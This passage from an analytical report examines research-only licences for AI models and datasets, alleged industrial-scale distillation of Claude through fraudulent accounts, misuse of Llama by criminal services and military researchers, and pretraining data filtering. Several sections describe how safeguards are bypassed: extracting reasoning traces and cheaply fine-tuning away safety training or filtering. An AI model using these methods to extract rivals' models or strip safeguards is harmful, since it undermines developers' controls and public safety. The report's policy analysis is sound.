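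Information about a model's origins is even scarcer. Only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models in the February 2026 audit declared their training datasets, and 29.6% declared a parent model. Documentation also shrinks as people reuse models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivative models' cards contained a phrase such as "automatically generated".

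Habit probably matters too. Programmers are used to choosing MIT or Apache for their own code and may not realise that a model comes with separate terms. Small companies often have no system for checking licences. A respondent in *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer* (2024), a study of legal practitioners who deal with software licences, said very small companies were "just flying by the seat of their pants". Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel the pressure to be open more strongly than they fear legal action, which fits the lack of lawsuits over model licences.

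Even a careful developer may not know which terms apply. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists several things that might count as derivatives of a model, including its outputs, a second model trained on those outputs, and a system that combines several models. Traditional open-source licences were not written for these cases.

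Some combinations of models cannot be lawfully licensed. Suppose a developer merges a model under a share-alike licence that permits sale and requires derivatives to use the same terms with a model under a non-commercial licence. If the result is a derivative of both, the first licence requires the developer to permit its sale, while the second requires the developer to forbid it. The developer can resolve the conflict only by getting permission from one of the owners or replacing one of the models.

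### What automatic checks can repair

Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype, LicenseRec, that detects licence conflicts and recommends a different licence for the program or model. They report that it could fix 86.4% of the conflicts between models and programs, meaning that at least one compatible licence exists for the program. If a programmer adopts the recommended licence, later users get an accurate warning, but a company that already sells a product built on the model still lacks permission.

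For conflicts between datasets and models, the figure was 78.0%. Jewitt and colleagues give a model trained on non-commercial data as an example of a conflict that relabelling can't solve. This is right for a developer who wants to sell the model, because relabelling can't remove the restriction on the data. But relabelling seems to solve the conflict if the developer is willing to label the model non-commercial too.

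LicenseRec also depends on the labels people give it. A tool that read "Modified MIT" on NVIDIA's page for MiniMax M2.7 could wrongly approve commercial use. Ajibode and colleagues trained software to predict missing labels from a model's settings and tags, and it was right about 74% of the time. Its predictions could help an auditor decide which models to examine first, but a company can't rely on them to establish permission, since they don't bind the model's owner.

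A simpler improvement would be for Hugging Face and GitHub to show the licences of a model's parents and datasets beside its own. Jewitt and colleagues recommend this, along with a warning when the terms conflict. They report that no existing tool tracks licences across both sites. Among datasets without a licence, the top 10% account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model built on such a dataset acquired a definite licence label. The owners of those few datasets could resolve much of the uncertainty by stating their terms.

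Warnings would help people who want to comply, but someone still has to act against those who don't. Hugging Face has occasionally done so. Gorwa and Veale describe how it removed a fine-tuned model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Staff cited the licence of an earlier component in the model's chain and concluded that people were using the model for political purposes, which that licence did not allow. Hugging Face applied the restriction to the fine-tuned model only because someone complained and staff read the terms.

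### How to measure commercial breach

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, note that scanning code can reveal which model a program uses but may not reveal what people use the program for. They run a website that generates RAILs, and found that research-only versions were the most popular of the three types offered. Developers who choose these licences are often academics or small organisations with little means of tracking their models.

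A study of actual licence breaches would have to start with commercial products instead of public code. Researchers could test a random sample of paid apps and online services for a fixed list of research-only models. Some apps contain the weights, which researchers could compare directly with the originals. Online services would require fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers to chosen questions. McDuff and colleagues suggest fingerprints and watermarks as a basis for tracking violations.

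The researchers would then need to ask each developer, in confidence, whether the seller had bought a commercial licence. Otherwise, they would count licensed sellers as offenders. Lawyers would also have to judge doubtful cases, such as a hospital that charges for its services.

If about 5% of products were in breach, the study would need to test roughly 460 of them to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. Fingerprinting errors could easily distort such a low rate. If 1% of products contained a research-only model, and the test found all of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about half of the flagged products would not contain one. Researchers would first have to measure the error rates by trying the fingerprints on fine-tuned and unrelated models.

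Companies can also use a model internally without selling anything that outsiders could test. Anonymous surveys of engineers might reveal some of this use, although they may not know the licence or admit to ignoring it.

Even an accurate breach rate wouldn't show how many companies the licence had deterred. To estimate that, researchers could compare commercial use of similar models under different terms. MiniMax's M2.5 and M2.7 would be a reasonable pair, since the same company released them about two months apart and only M2.7's licence banned commercial use. The comparison would have to account for M2.7 being newer, because it would have attracted more companies under equal terms.

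## Research-only datasets and data generated by models

Datasets can also carry research-only terms, sometimes because the people who collected the data chose them and sometimes because others own the photographs or text in it. If a hosted model generated the text, its developer's terms may limit what customers do with it.

Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, give SQuAD as a typical collected dataset. Its creators took excerpts from 539 Wikipedia articles and hired people to write more than 100,000 questions about them. The creators could set terms for the questions, but Wikipedia's licence still covered the excerpts.

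| Kind of data | Example | Where restrictions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures or text collected for research | ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs | The collector's choice; the photographers' rights |
| Instruction examples that a model wrote | Alpaca's 52,000 examples | The model's terms; the researchers' choice |
| Chat logs | ShareGPT, about 77,000 conversations with ChatGPT | The model's terms; the users' privacy and their rights in what they typed |
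| Reasoning traces, the steps a model writes on the way to an answer | Traces that rivals allegedly sought from Claude | The model's terms |

### Stanford's Alpaca

In March 2023 academics had no easy way to study a model that followed instructions as well as the commercial ones. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford built one, *Alpaca*, for less than $600. They began with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project. They gave these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as examples and asked it to write more. It produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500.

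The group then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples, which took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small, and the group noted that Alpaca made up facts more often than the OpenAI model did.

Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca for three reasons: LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms banned using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. OpenAI's ban differed from a research-only term. Customers could sell text the model wrote, but the ban arguably applied even to a free academic model that competed with OpenAI's. Prohibiting commercial use therefore complied with LLaMA's licence, but not clearly with OpenAI's terms.

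The group put a demonstration online with a content filter and a hidden statistical watermark in the model's text. It later took the demonstration down, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies, but the data and code stayed public. The group asked Meta for guidance on the weights and eventually released a "weight diff", according to a copy of the project's contents list in dasarpai's *Stanford Alpaca*. This file holds the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, so it is useless to anyone without LLaMA. By then, LLaMA was already circulating by torrent.

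Taori and colleagues argued that releasing the data and weights added minimal further risk once they had published the recipe. Their argument is persuasive, since anyone with $600 and a copy of LLaMA could have repeated the work. But they also chose to publish the recipe, which they acknowledged could help people build harmful models.

Others soon copied the method. Mahari and colleagues list GPT-4-Alpaca (55,000 examples), Code Alpaca (20,000 programming tasks) and UltraChat (about 1.5 million conversations). They also note that the programming model WizardCoder was licensed for commercial use although its developers had trained it on OpenAI's outputs. In September 2023, Alpaca's own data was getting about 100,000 downloads a month, while Dolly 15k, which people had written without a model's help, was getting about 10 million. Automated downloads can inflate such counts, but the gap suggests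 that developers valued data free of a competitor's terms.

### Does a model inherit its dataset's terms?

A company that trains a product on a non-commercial dataset has to copy the dataset, which probably exceeds its permission whatever the legal status of the finished model. The case is harder if a university trains the model and releases it under the Apache licence, and the company downloads only the model.

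The best argument that the restriction still applies is that the licence would otherwise achieve very little, because any company could wait for a university to do the training. Mahari and colleagues add that a dataset made for machine learning has a stronger claim to protection than text scraped from the web. American fair use depends partly on whether the new use serves a different purpose from the original. The creators of an instruction dataset, unlike a novelist, make their work for training models, so a company that trains on it is using it for its intended purpose.

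However, a model doesn't normally contain its training examples in readable form, and it is unclear whether it counts as a "derivative" or "adapted" work under licences written for software or art. The company that downloads the model has never agreed to the dataset's terms. The dataset's creators may own only their annotations or selection of material.

Software developers have mostly acted as if a dataset's terms don't apply to models trained on it. Keras and PyTorch, two popular toolkits for building models, include models trained on ImageNet, whose terms allow only non-commercial research and education. When users asked whether they could sell products built on these models, a PyTorch representative replied that the weights "may be considered derivative enough to be ok for commercial use" but that there was no official answer. A Keras representative said weights generally have their own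 licence and advised consulting a lawyer.

A non-commercial dataset licence probably binds anyone who trains a model on the data, especially if they clicked to accept its terms, but it gives the owner a weak claim against people who later use the model. Dataset owners could reduce the doubt by stating what the terms mean for trained models, for example by using the Montreal Data License template.

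A ban on training with a hosted model's outputs is even weaker against third parties, because it is only a contract with the account holder. Henderson and Lemley write that such terms "don't 'run with' the output" once a user posts it online. The table shows how this applies to Alpaca.

| Who | LLaMA's licence | OpenAI's ban on competing models |
|---|---|---|
| The Stanford group | Accepted | Accepted |
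| A start-up fine-tunes LLaMA on the 52,000 examples | Applies if it accepted the licence | Doubtful, unless it has its own OpenAI account |
| A start-up fine-tunes Pythia on them | Irrelevant | The same |
| A company downloads the Pythia version | Irrelevant | Probably no agreement |

A start-up with an OpenAI account is in a worse position because OpenAI's ban covers "output from the Services", which could include output generated by someone else. Both start-ups would also face Stanford's ban on commercial use, but Stanford probably has few enforceable rights in machine-generated text.

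Mahari and colleagues thought it unclear whether projects like Stanford's breach OpenAI's terms merely by publishing their data. A dataset is not a competing model, but its publishers can foresee that someone will use it to make one. In 2023, a news report alleged that a prominent researcher had resigned from Google because the company had trained its chatbot, Bard, on ChatGPT's output. Google denied it, and the researcher returned soon afterwards.

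### Face datasets after their withdrawal

The best early evidence on what happens to research-only data comes from images of faces. For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied 946 papers that cited any of three datasets or their derivatives. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of photographs of well-known people. DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus. Labeled Faces in the Wild, from 2007, was a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person.

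Microsoft and researchers at Duke took their datasets down in April 2019, after critics objected to how the images were gathered and how others used them. Microsoft said only that "the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for violating the university's research ethics rules, but not through the dataset's official channels. Researchers who looked for either dataset would have found a dead or empty page, with no instruction to stop using the data.

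Many researchers kept using the datasets after they were withdrawn. Peng and colleagues read about a fifth of the papers that cited each withdrawn dataset and found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers from 2020. If the rest were similar, the totals for that year would be about 270 and 365. Most of this use was through derivatives, such as cropped or cleaned versions, which stayed online after the originals were withdrawn. MS-Celeb-1M itself was still available by torrent and on the Internet Archive.

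Of the 41 derivatives that Peng and colleagues identified, 21 made a new application of the images possible, such as recognising people who wear masks. Seven added labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness". The people in the photographs had not agreed to any of this, and a rule against commercial use did not prevent it.

The licence for the MS-Celeb-1M dataset allowed only non-commercial research and forbade passing on derivatives. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories offering models trained on it. Three kept the research-only condition, and the other 18 used licences that allowed commercial use. The researchers had less evidence that companies had used the models, and it came from 14 online discussions about models trained on non-commercial data. In one, a person wrote that more or less everyone assumes such licences don't apply to the model, "because it would be extremely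 inconvenient if they did". Peng and colleagues called this evidence preliminary and anecdotal.

They also noted that a non-commercial licence may permit the uses that worry people most. A police force that trains a tracking system on DukeMTMC isn't acting commercially, but it could do more harm to the people filmed than a company selling photo albums would. A research-only licence would exclude routine policing, though perhaps not a police laboratory's experiments.

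### The 2023 audit of dataset licences

Two years later, Mahari and colleagues checked the licences of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 collections. They searched each dataset's paper, code page and hosting page for terms that its creators had applied to the data. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed no licence for about 70% of the datasets. After the manual search, about 30% still had none.

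The labels that did exist were often wrong. Of the 432 datasets that the audit classed as non-commercial or academic-only, Hugging Face showed a restrictive label for 93, no label for 217, and a label that allowed commercial use for 122. A company that relied on the site would have seen a warning for only about a fifth of them. Mahari and colleagues think people often mistake the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

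However, the team counted OpenAI's ban on competing models as a non-commercial licence "for simplicity". OpenAI's models had annotated about 12% of the datasets, so this choice may account for much of the restricted group. Some labels that the audit marked as wrong may instead reflect a defensible view that OpenAI's contract binds only its customers. The choice also affects the finding that the share of restricted datasets rose from an average of 20% in earlier years to 61% in 2023.

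The audit also found that restricted datasets covered more kinds of task and had much longer answers than commercially usable ones. About 45% of the restricted datasets contained machine-written text, compared with 13% of the commercially usable ones. Academics could use both groups, but a cautious start-up had to avoid the more varied restricted datasets.

Both studies are now dated, and the sites and datasets they covered have changed. But Jewitt and colleagues' much larger audits of 2025 and 2026 found that the labelling problem persists.

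### Distillation from hosted models

Stanford used OpenAI's outputs openly, but American developers now accuse Chinese competitors of doing the same covertly and on a far larger scale. Anthropic itself calls distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, "widely used and legitimate", because developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission.

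OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025 of improperly building on ChatGPT (冯, *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责*, 2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic published a more detailed accusation the same month.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Relative to Alpaca's 52,000 examples | Alleged targets |
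|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 3 times | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 65 times | Programming, use of tools and computers, vision, later reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 250 times | Programming and use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. Each request could look harmless, such as a prompt asking Claude to act as a data analyst. Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some of DeepSeek's alleged prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to that answer, which produces reasoning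 traces for training another model.

Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details make the accusation fairly credible, but outsiders can't check most of them without Anthropic's records. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

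In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against it so far. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

*Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, denied that the model was a distilled copy and attributed its performance to an original architecture. Dean Ball of OpenAI criticised the release on other grounds but agreed that distillation could not explain K3's performance. When the White House still accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).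 But Huang's denial doesn't rule out the lesser charge that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, since a company can do that and still design its own architecture.

On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies named six Chinese developers, including Alibaba and the three that Anthropic had accused in February. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' model development. Bo An, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Global Times that this claim didn't match the public evidence, which showed companies making real gains in efficiency with limited computing power. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI.

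China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusations were groundless, that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used, and that it would retaliate against any measures. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the ministry also alleged a double standard. 虎嗅网's *美国指控中国AI企业工业规模蒸馏模型，商务部驳斥称于事无凭于法无据* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the ministry, cites Nvidia, which openly trains models on text generated by Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. This example shows that the technique is normal, but Alibaba and DeepSeek released those models under permissive licences, while Anthropic forbids training rival models on Claude's answers.

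On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said the campaign began in the first week of July, according to IT之家's *OpenAI称其遭遇有组织蒸馏，将矛头指向月之暗面* (2026). Moonshot launched K3 on 17 July, so the campaign could have contributed little to K3, though it might have helped later models. Large-scale extraction probably happened, but nobody outside the companies knows how much it improved the resulting models.

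### Whether to release the data

The case for releasing instruction examples like Alpaca's is strong. If two laboratories fine-tune different models on the same 52,000 examples, they can attribute differences in the results to the models rather than the data. They need the examples themselves for this, and nobody can generate a fresh set with text-davinci-003, the model that produced Alpaca's, because OpenAI has retired it. The examples contain little personal information, and rivals could make something similar cheaply.

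Reasoning traces from a leading model are more valuable to a competitor. If several million were made public, even with a research-only label, a rival could train on them without opening fraudulent accounts to collect its own. Anthropic also warns that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A developer can add its own, but Alpaca's team had not added adequate ones. A smaller sample would still let scientists study how models reason while giving a competitor less to train on.

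Efforts to prevent copying also affect scientists who never release any data. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because fraudsters exploited these, along with start-up accounts, most often. Legitimate doctoral students now have to prove more to get access.

Chat logs raise the most serious privacy problem, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and families. 财新网's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and others of misusing their own users' data in distillation. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a brief second-hand summary, lists the alleged methods as feeding users' conversations into Claude, secretly passing customers' requests to it, and buying transcripts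 from resellers. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers the trade in transcripts harder to stop than direct extraction because the buyer never has to contact the model's developer.

A non-commercial licence does little to protect the people in these conversations. A researcher who recognises a neighbour in a chat log has invaded the neighbour's privacy even if no money is made from it. Asking users for consent and removing identifying details before release would protect them better, although an unusual story can identify someone even without a name. For logs that remain sensitive after that, an institution could hold the data, run researchers' analyses and return only the results. This would also let scientists examine a dataset after its creators withdraw it, which Peng and colleagues say may be necessary because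 systems trained on it remain in use.

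## How much the licences reduce misuse

Meta gave preventing misuse as one reason for the research-only terms on OPT-175B and the first LLaMA. Such terms reduce misuse only if some people who would misuse the model can't get round them and can't do the same harm with another model. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model. If its licence deters 5% of them, and nine in ten of those switch to an equally good model, it prevents five cases of misuse, compared with 50 if no equally good model exists. Nobody has measured these proportions for a real licence.

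Research-only terms are poorly suited to preventing misuse because they restrict commercial use rather than harmful use. Unless the licence also bans particular purposes, a weapons laboratory can argue that its work is non-commercial research.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing a new model with both existing tools and proprietary models. If the model only reproduces what people can get cheaply elsewhere, the framework treats the added risk as minimal. It also notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

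The result depends heavily on which existing models are used as the baseline. Suppose the best hosted model is excellent at finding flaws in software, the best open-weight model is mediocre, and a developer is about to release the weights of a model that falls between the two. The release would still give attackers something new, because the hosted model's developer can refuse requests and close accounts. The framework reserves its most intensive testing for releases that surpass closed models. A lower threshold is probably better for deciding whether to restrict the weights, based on whether the model surpasses the open-weight models that people can already download.

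A research-only licence can prevent very little misuse of a model that is behind existing open-weight models, because anyone it deters can download a better one. If the model is well ahead, there is no such substitute, so restricting access could matter a great deal. But people also have more reason to break the terms of the licence on such a model, as the leak of LLaMA showed.

Any such lead is also short. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and Mozilla's ranking of September 2026 put the gap at about four months. If the gap is four months, a perfectly effective restriction on a model as capable as the best closed ones would delay public access to similar abilities by about that long. Software companies could fix many flaws in that time, but biological defences take much longer to prepare.

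The gap could widen again if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights. Restrictions on the remaining models would then have more effect because there would be fewer substitutes. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent as models such as Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

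### Four kinds of user

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that developers work out who might misuse a model before they release its weights, since they can't reverse the release afterwards. The table applies this approach to four kinds of user and shows whether each measure would stop them. Developers can monitor use only through hosted access, not after users download the model.

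| User | Licence | Identity check before download | Monitoring of a hosted model | Missing capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant company | Usually | Adds little | Catches mistakes | Only if the harm depends on it |
| Careless user | Rarely | No | Often | Limits the damage |
| Criminal | No | Causes delay, unless copies are circulating | Sometimes | Only if restoring it or switching models is too hard |
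| State-backed laboratory | No | Unlikely | Sometimes, but it can use its own model | Unlikely |

A start-up that complies with licences can still cause harm unintentionally, for example by building a counselling app on a model that sometimes encourages self-harm. A research-only licence would keep that app off the market, which is useful when the model's developer knows that it lacks safeguards, as Meta did with OPT-175B. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model wouldn't prevent this harm, because bad counselling comes from poor judgement.

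A careless user may comply with the licence and still expose others to harm. For example, a doctoral student who left OPT-175B running on an unprotected university server would not have broken its licence. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying language models that people ran on computers reachable from the internet. According to Carrier Management (2026), they warned that hackers could take over such machines to produce spam, phishing messages or disinformation. Many of the models were versions of Llama and Gemma, but the researchers did not report how many had research-only terms. A developer could reduce this risk by asking applicants how they will secure the weights.

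Identity checks are poor at stopping misuse by people with genuine credentials. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons. A reviewer who only confirmed that applicants were scientists might have approved them. Anthropic could act because the work passed through its servers, and it could not have noticed the same work on downloaded weights. Its monitoring is still far from complete, as the thousands of fraudulent accounts in the distillation dispute show.

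A state-backed laboratory can apply through a civilian university, obtain a copy from someone else, or use a model from its own country. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company's main concern was authoritarian governments building models more powerful than America's. He thinks this danger is the same whether or not those governments publish the weights. Licences on American models don't affect it either.

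### The Chinese military's use of Llama

The best-documented breach of a model's terms is the use of Llama for Chinese military research. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters investigation, describes a paper by six researchers, some of them at institutes of the army's Academy of Military Science. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogue records to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning, training and command decisions. Reuters also reported that two researchers at the state aircraft manufacturer AVIC had used Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming, and that another paper described its use in policing.

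Meta's terms banned military use. Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", and the company said it took measures to prevent misuse. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, questioned what the researchers could have achieved with so few records. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* reports that Meta also argued an outdated version of Llama hardly mattered when China was spending so much on its own AI.

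Days later, Meta promoted Llama for American national security work, although the model's licence banned military use (Fortune, 2024). Meta can waive its own ban, so this broke no rule, but it suggests that the company objected to particular armies more than to military use in general.

It isn't certain which licence the ChatBIT researchers broke. Pomfret and Pang call the base model Llama 2 but date it to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also mentions Llama 2, but cites the paper on the first LLaMA and gives a training set of one trillion words and word fragments, which matches the earlier model. If ChatBIT was built on that model, it is a rare documented case of military use of research-only weights. The researchers could have taken the weights from the torrent, so Meta's review of applicants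 would not have stopped them.

The army's gain was probably modest. ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model derived from LLaMA, on scores that compare a model's wording with a reference text, but these are a poor guide to its value in war. The AVIC researchers reported that their method improved jamming scores in a simulation by roughly 25–31%. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities, and its creators did not say whether it had entered service.

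Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, called Meta's restrictions "paper tigers". That is a fair description of their effect on a foreign army. The researchers named Llama in published papers, so they evidently saw little reason to hide that they had used it. They would need Meta's models even less today, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models.

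### Restricted models in criminal services

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, provide the closest link between misuse and type of licence. They identified 11,598 "uncensored" models, meaning models without proper safeguards, on Hugging Face. They then used settings pages, user discussions and network traffic to identify the models behind web applications that advertised uncensored services. They found 52 applications that used uncensored models. Most offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

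These 52 applications used 98 uncensored models. The licences of 25 models (25.5%) forbade commercial use, and 25 applications (48%) used at least one of those models. Non-commercial terms therefore failed to stop about half of these operators, though some of those 25 applications may be among the 15 that offered free access.

The study can't show how many operators such terms deterred, because its sample leaves out anyone who gave up or chose a different model for that reason. A quarter is far more than the 3% of labelled models across Hugging Face that Jewitt and colleagues found to be non-commercial. This may be because the hobbyists who make role-play models choose non-commercial licences more often than other developers do, rather than because criminals prefer restricted models.

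A licence breach is also a poor measure of harm. A non-commercial licence forbids charging adults for fictional role-play, but it may not forbid a free site that helps people write malware. One of the services in the study, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users, and reports linked it to prompts describing child sexual abuse, which is far more serious than charging for access.

An earlier study, *Malla* (2024), examined malicious chatbots that criminals sold to each other, many of them in 2023. Two ran on Pygmalion-13B, a fine-tuned version of the first LLaMA, so their operators were profiting from weights that Meta had released for non-commercial research. Others abused OpenAI's hosted Davinci models. The sellers of WormGPT, which took in about $28,000 in under two months, claimed to use GPT-J, a fully open model. Criminals were evidently willing to use any model that worked, whether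 or not its terms were restrictive.

The study tested 22 working programs that the services had written to attack two known software flaws, and none succeeded. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of older emails that people had written without such models. On this evidence, the models added little to what criminals could already do.

Models have become much more capable since then. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic hosts Mythos and at first gave access only to trusted organisations. If someone published the weights of a model that capable before others had a comparable one, the marginal risk would be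 far greater than it was with LLaMA.

For images, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 1.4 million downloads of versions of Flux and Stable Diffusion that people had made to imitate particular women. The downloads came from Civitai, a site for sharing image models. The count does not separate models by licence, so it can't show whether restrictive terms reduced the number of downloads.

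Researchers can trace very little misuse to a particular type of licence. They have documented breaches, but nobody appears to have compared misuse of similar models under research-only and permissive licences. Özcan and colleagues warn that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far is not evidence that they are safe. It isn't evidence that licences have worked either, since most of those models had licences that were permissive or allowed most commercial use.

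### Where licences probably help

Licences are most likely to reduce misuse when they influence the businesses that make a model easy to use. A fraudster with a laptop can use a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B only if someone else hosts it. Large hosts have lawyers and want to protect their reputations, so they have reason to seek permission, as Ollama did for MiniMax M2.7. Casper and colleagues note that a model can become much less accessible when hosts stop serving it. A research-only licence could keep reputable hosts from ever offering the model.

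A developer that licenses hosts individually could require them to filter requests, keep records and close abusive accounts. This might be the most useful safety function of a ban on commercial use. But the developer would have to ask for these safeguards, and MiniMax said its concern about hosts was the quality of their service.

The argument is weaker for smaller models, because people can run them without a host. About three-quarters of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified were compressed versions, which need less memory and computing power. Someone with a good gaming computer could run many of them at home.

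Licences also give platforms grounds for removing a model. Hugging Face used an earlier component's terms to justify taking down the model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice. Such grounds are most useful when a model is objectionable but doesn't clearly break the platform's own rules. But removal has to happen quickly, and Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face relied on users to report harmful models. By the time of their study, 3,826 of the uncensored models (33%) were also available on at least one of five other platforms, so removing them from one platform would have left copies elsewhere.

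The effect on norms is harder to judge. A research-only label indicates that the developer considers a model unfinished or risky, and an ethics committee or an employer can point to it when someone proposes a reckless project. The label becomes much less persuasive if developers also use it just to protect their income. A user who knows that Mistral adopted non-commercial terms for business reasons has no reason to treat them as a safety warning.

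Licences probably prevent some accidents and some casual misuse. They do much less to stop people who intend serious harm, and most of the concern about releasing powerful models is about those people.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training, often at little cost. Some developers therefore try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data.

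In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. They searched the data for documents containing certain terms and, in one version, used a small model to decide which of the flagged documents were harmless enough to keep. They then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered and some on unfiltered data. The stricter filter, which removed every flagged document, cut about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power.

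The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on tests of the targeted subject and just as well on general tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on that subject, covering about 300 million words and word fragments. This was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool.

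In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a similar test on protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. These models treat a protein as a sequence of letters, one for each of its building blocks, and learn to predict missing letters. The researchers trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used model, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They withheld viral proteins from some versions and compared the results.

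Filtering made the models worse at predicting the missing parts of viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. It had more effect on larger models. When the team increased the size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model became much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The filtered model improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

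But further training on the withheld proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself.

The two studies are more consistent than they first appear. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. Withstanding ten thousand steps is impressive compared with other safeguards, but running that many is cheap for anyone with the right data and enough skill. Most of the relevant protein data is public, and skill is becoming less of an obstacle. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from biological models, and says that filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them.

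The protein study is limited because the team trained each model only once and tested how well the models handled viral proteins, not whether anyone could use them to cause harm. For other subjects, Casper and colleagues report that filtering a whole field of science can have lasting effects, while filtering toxic language or a narrow scientific topic does not. Filtering may be least useful in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

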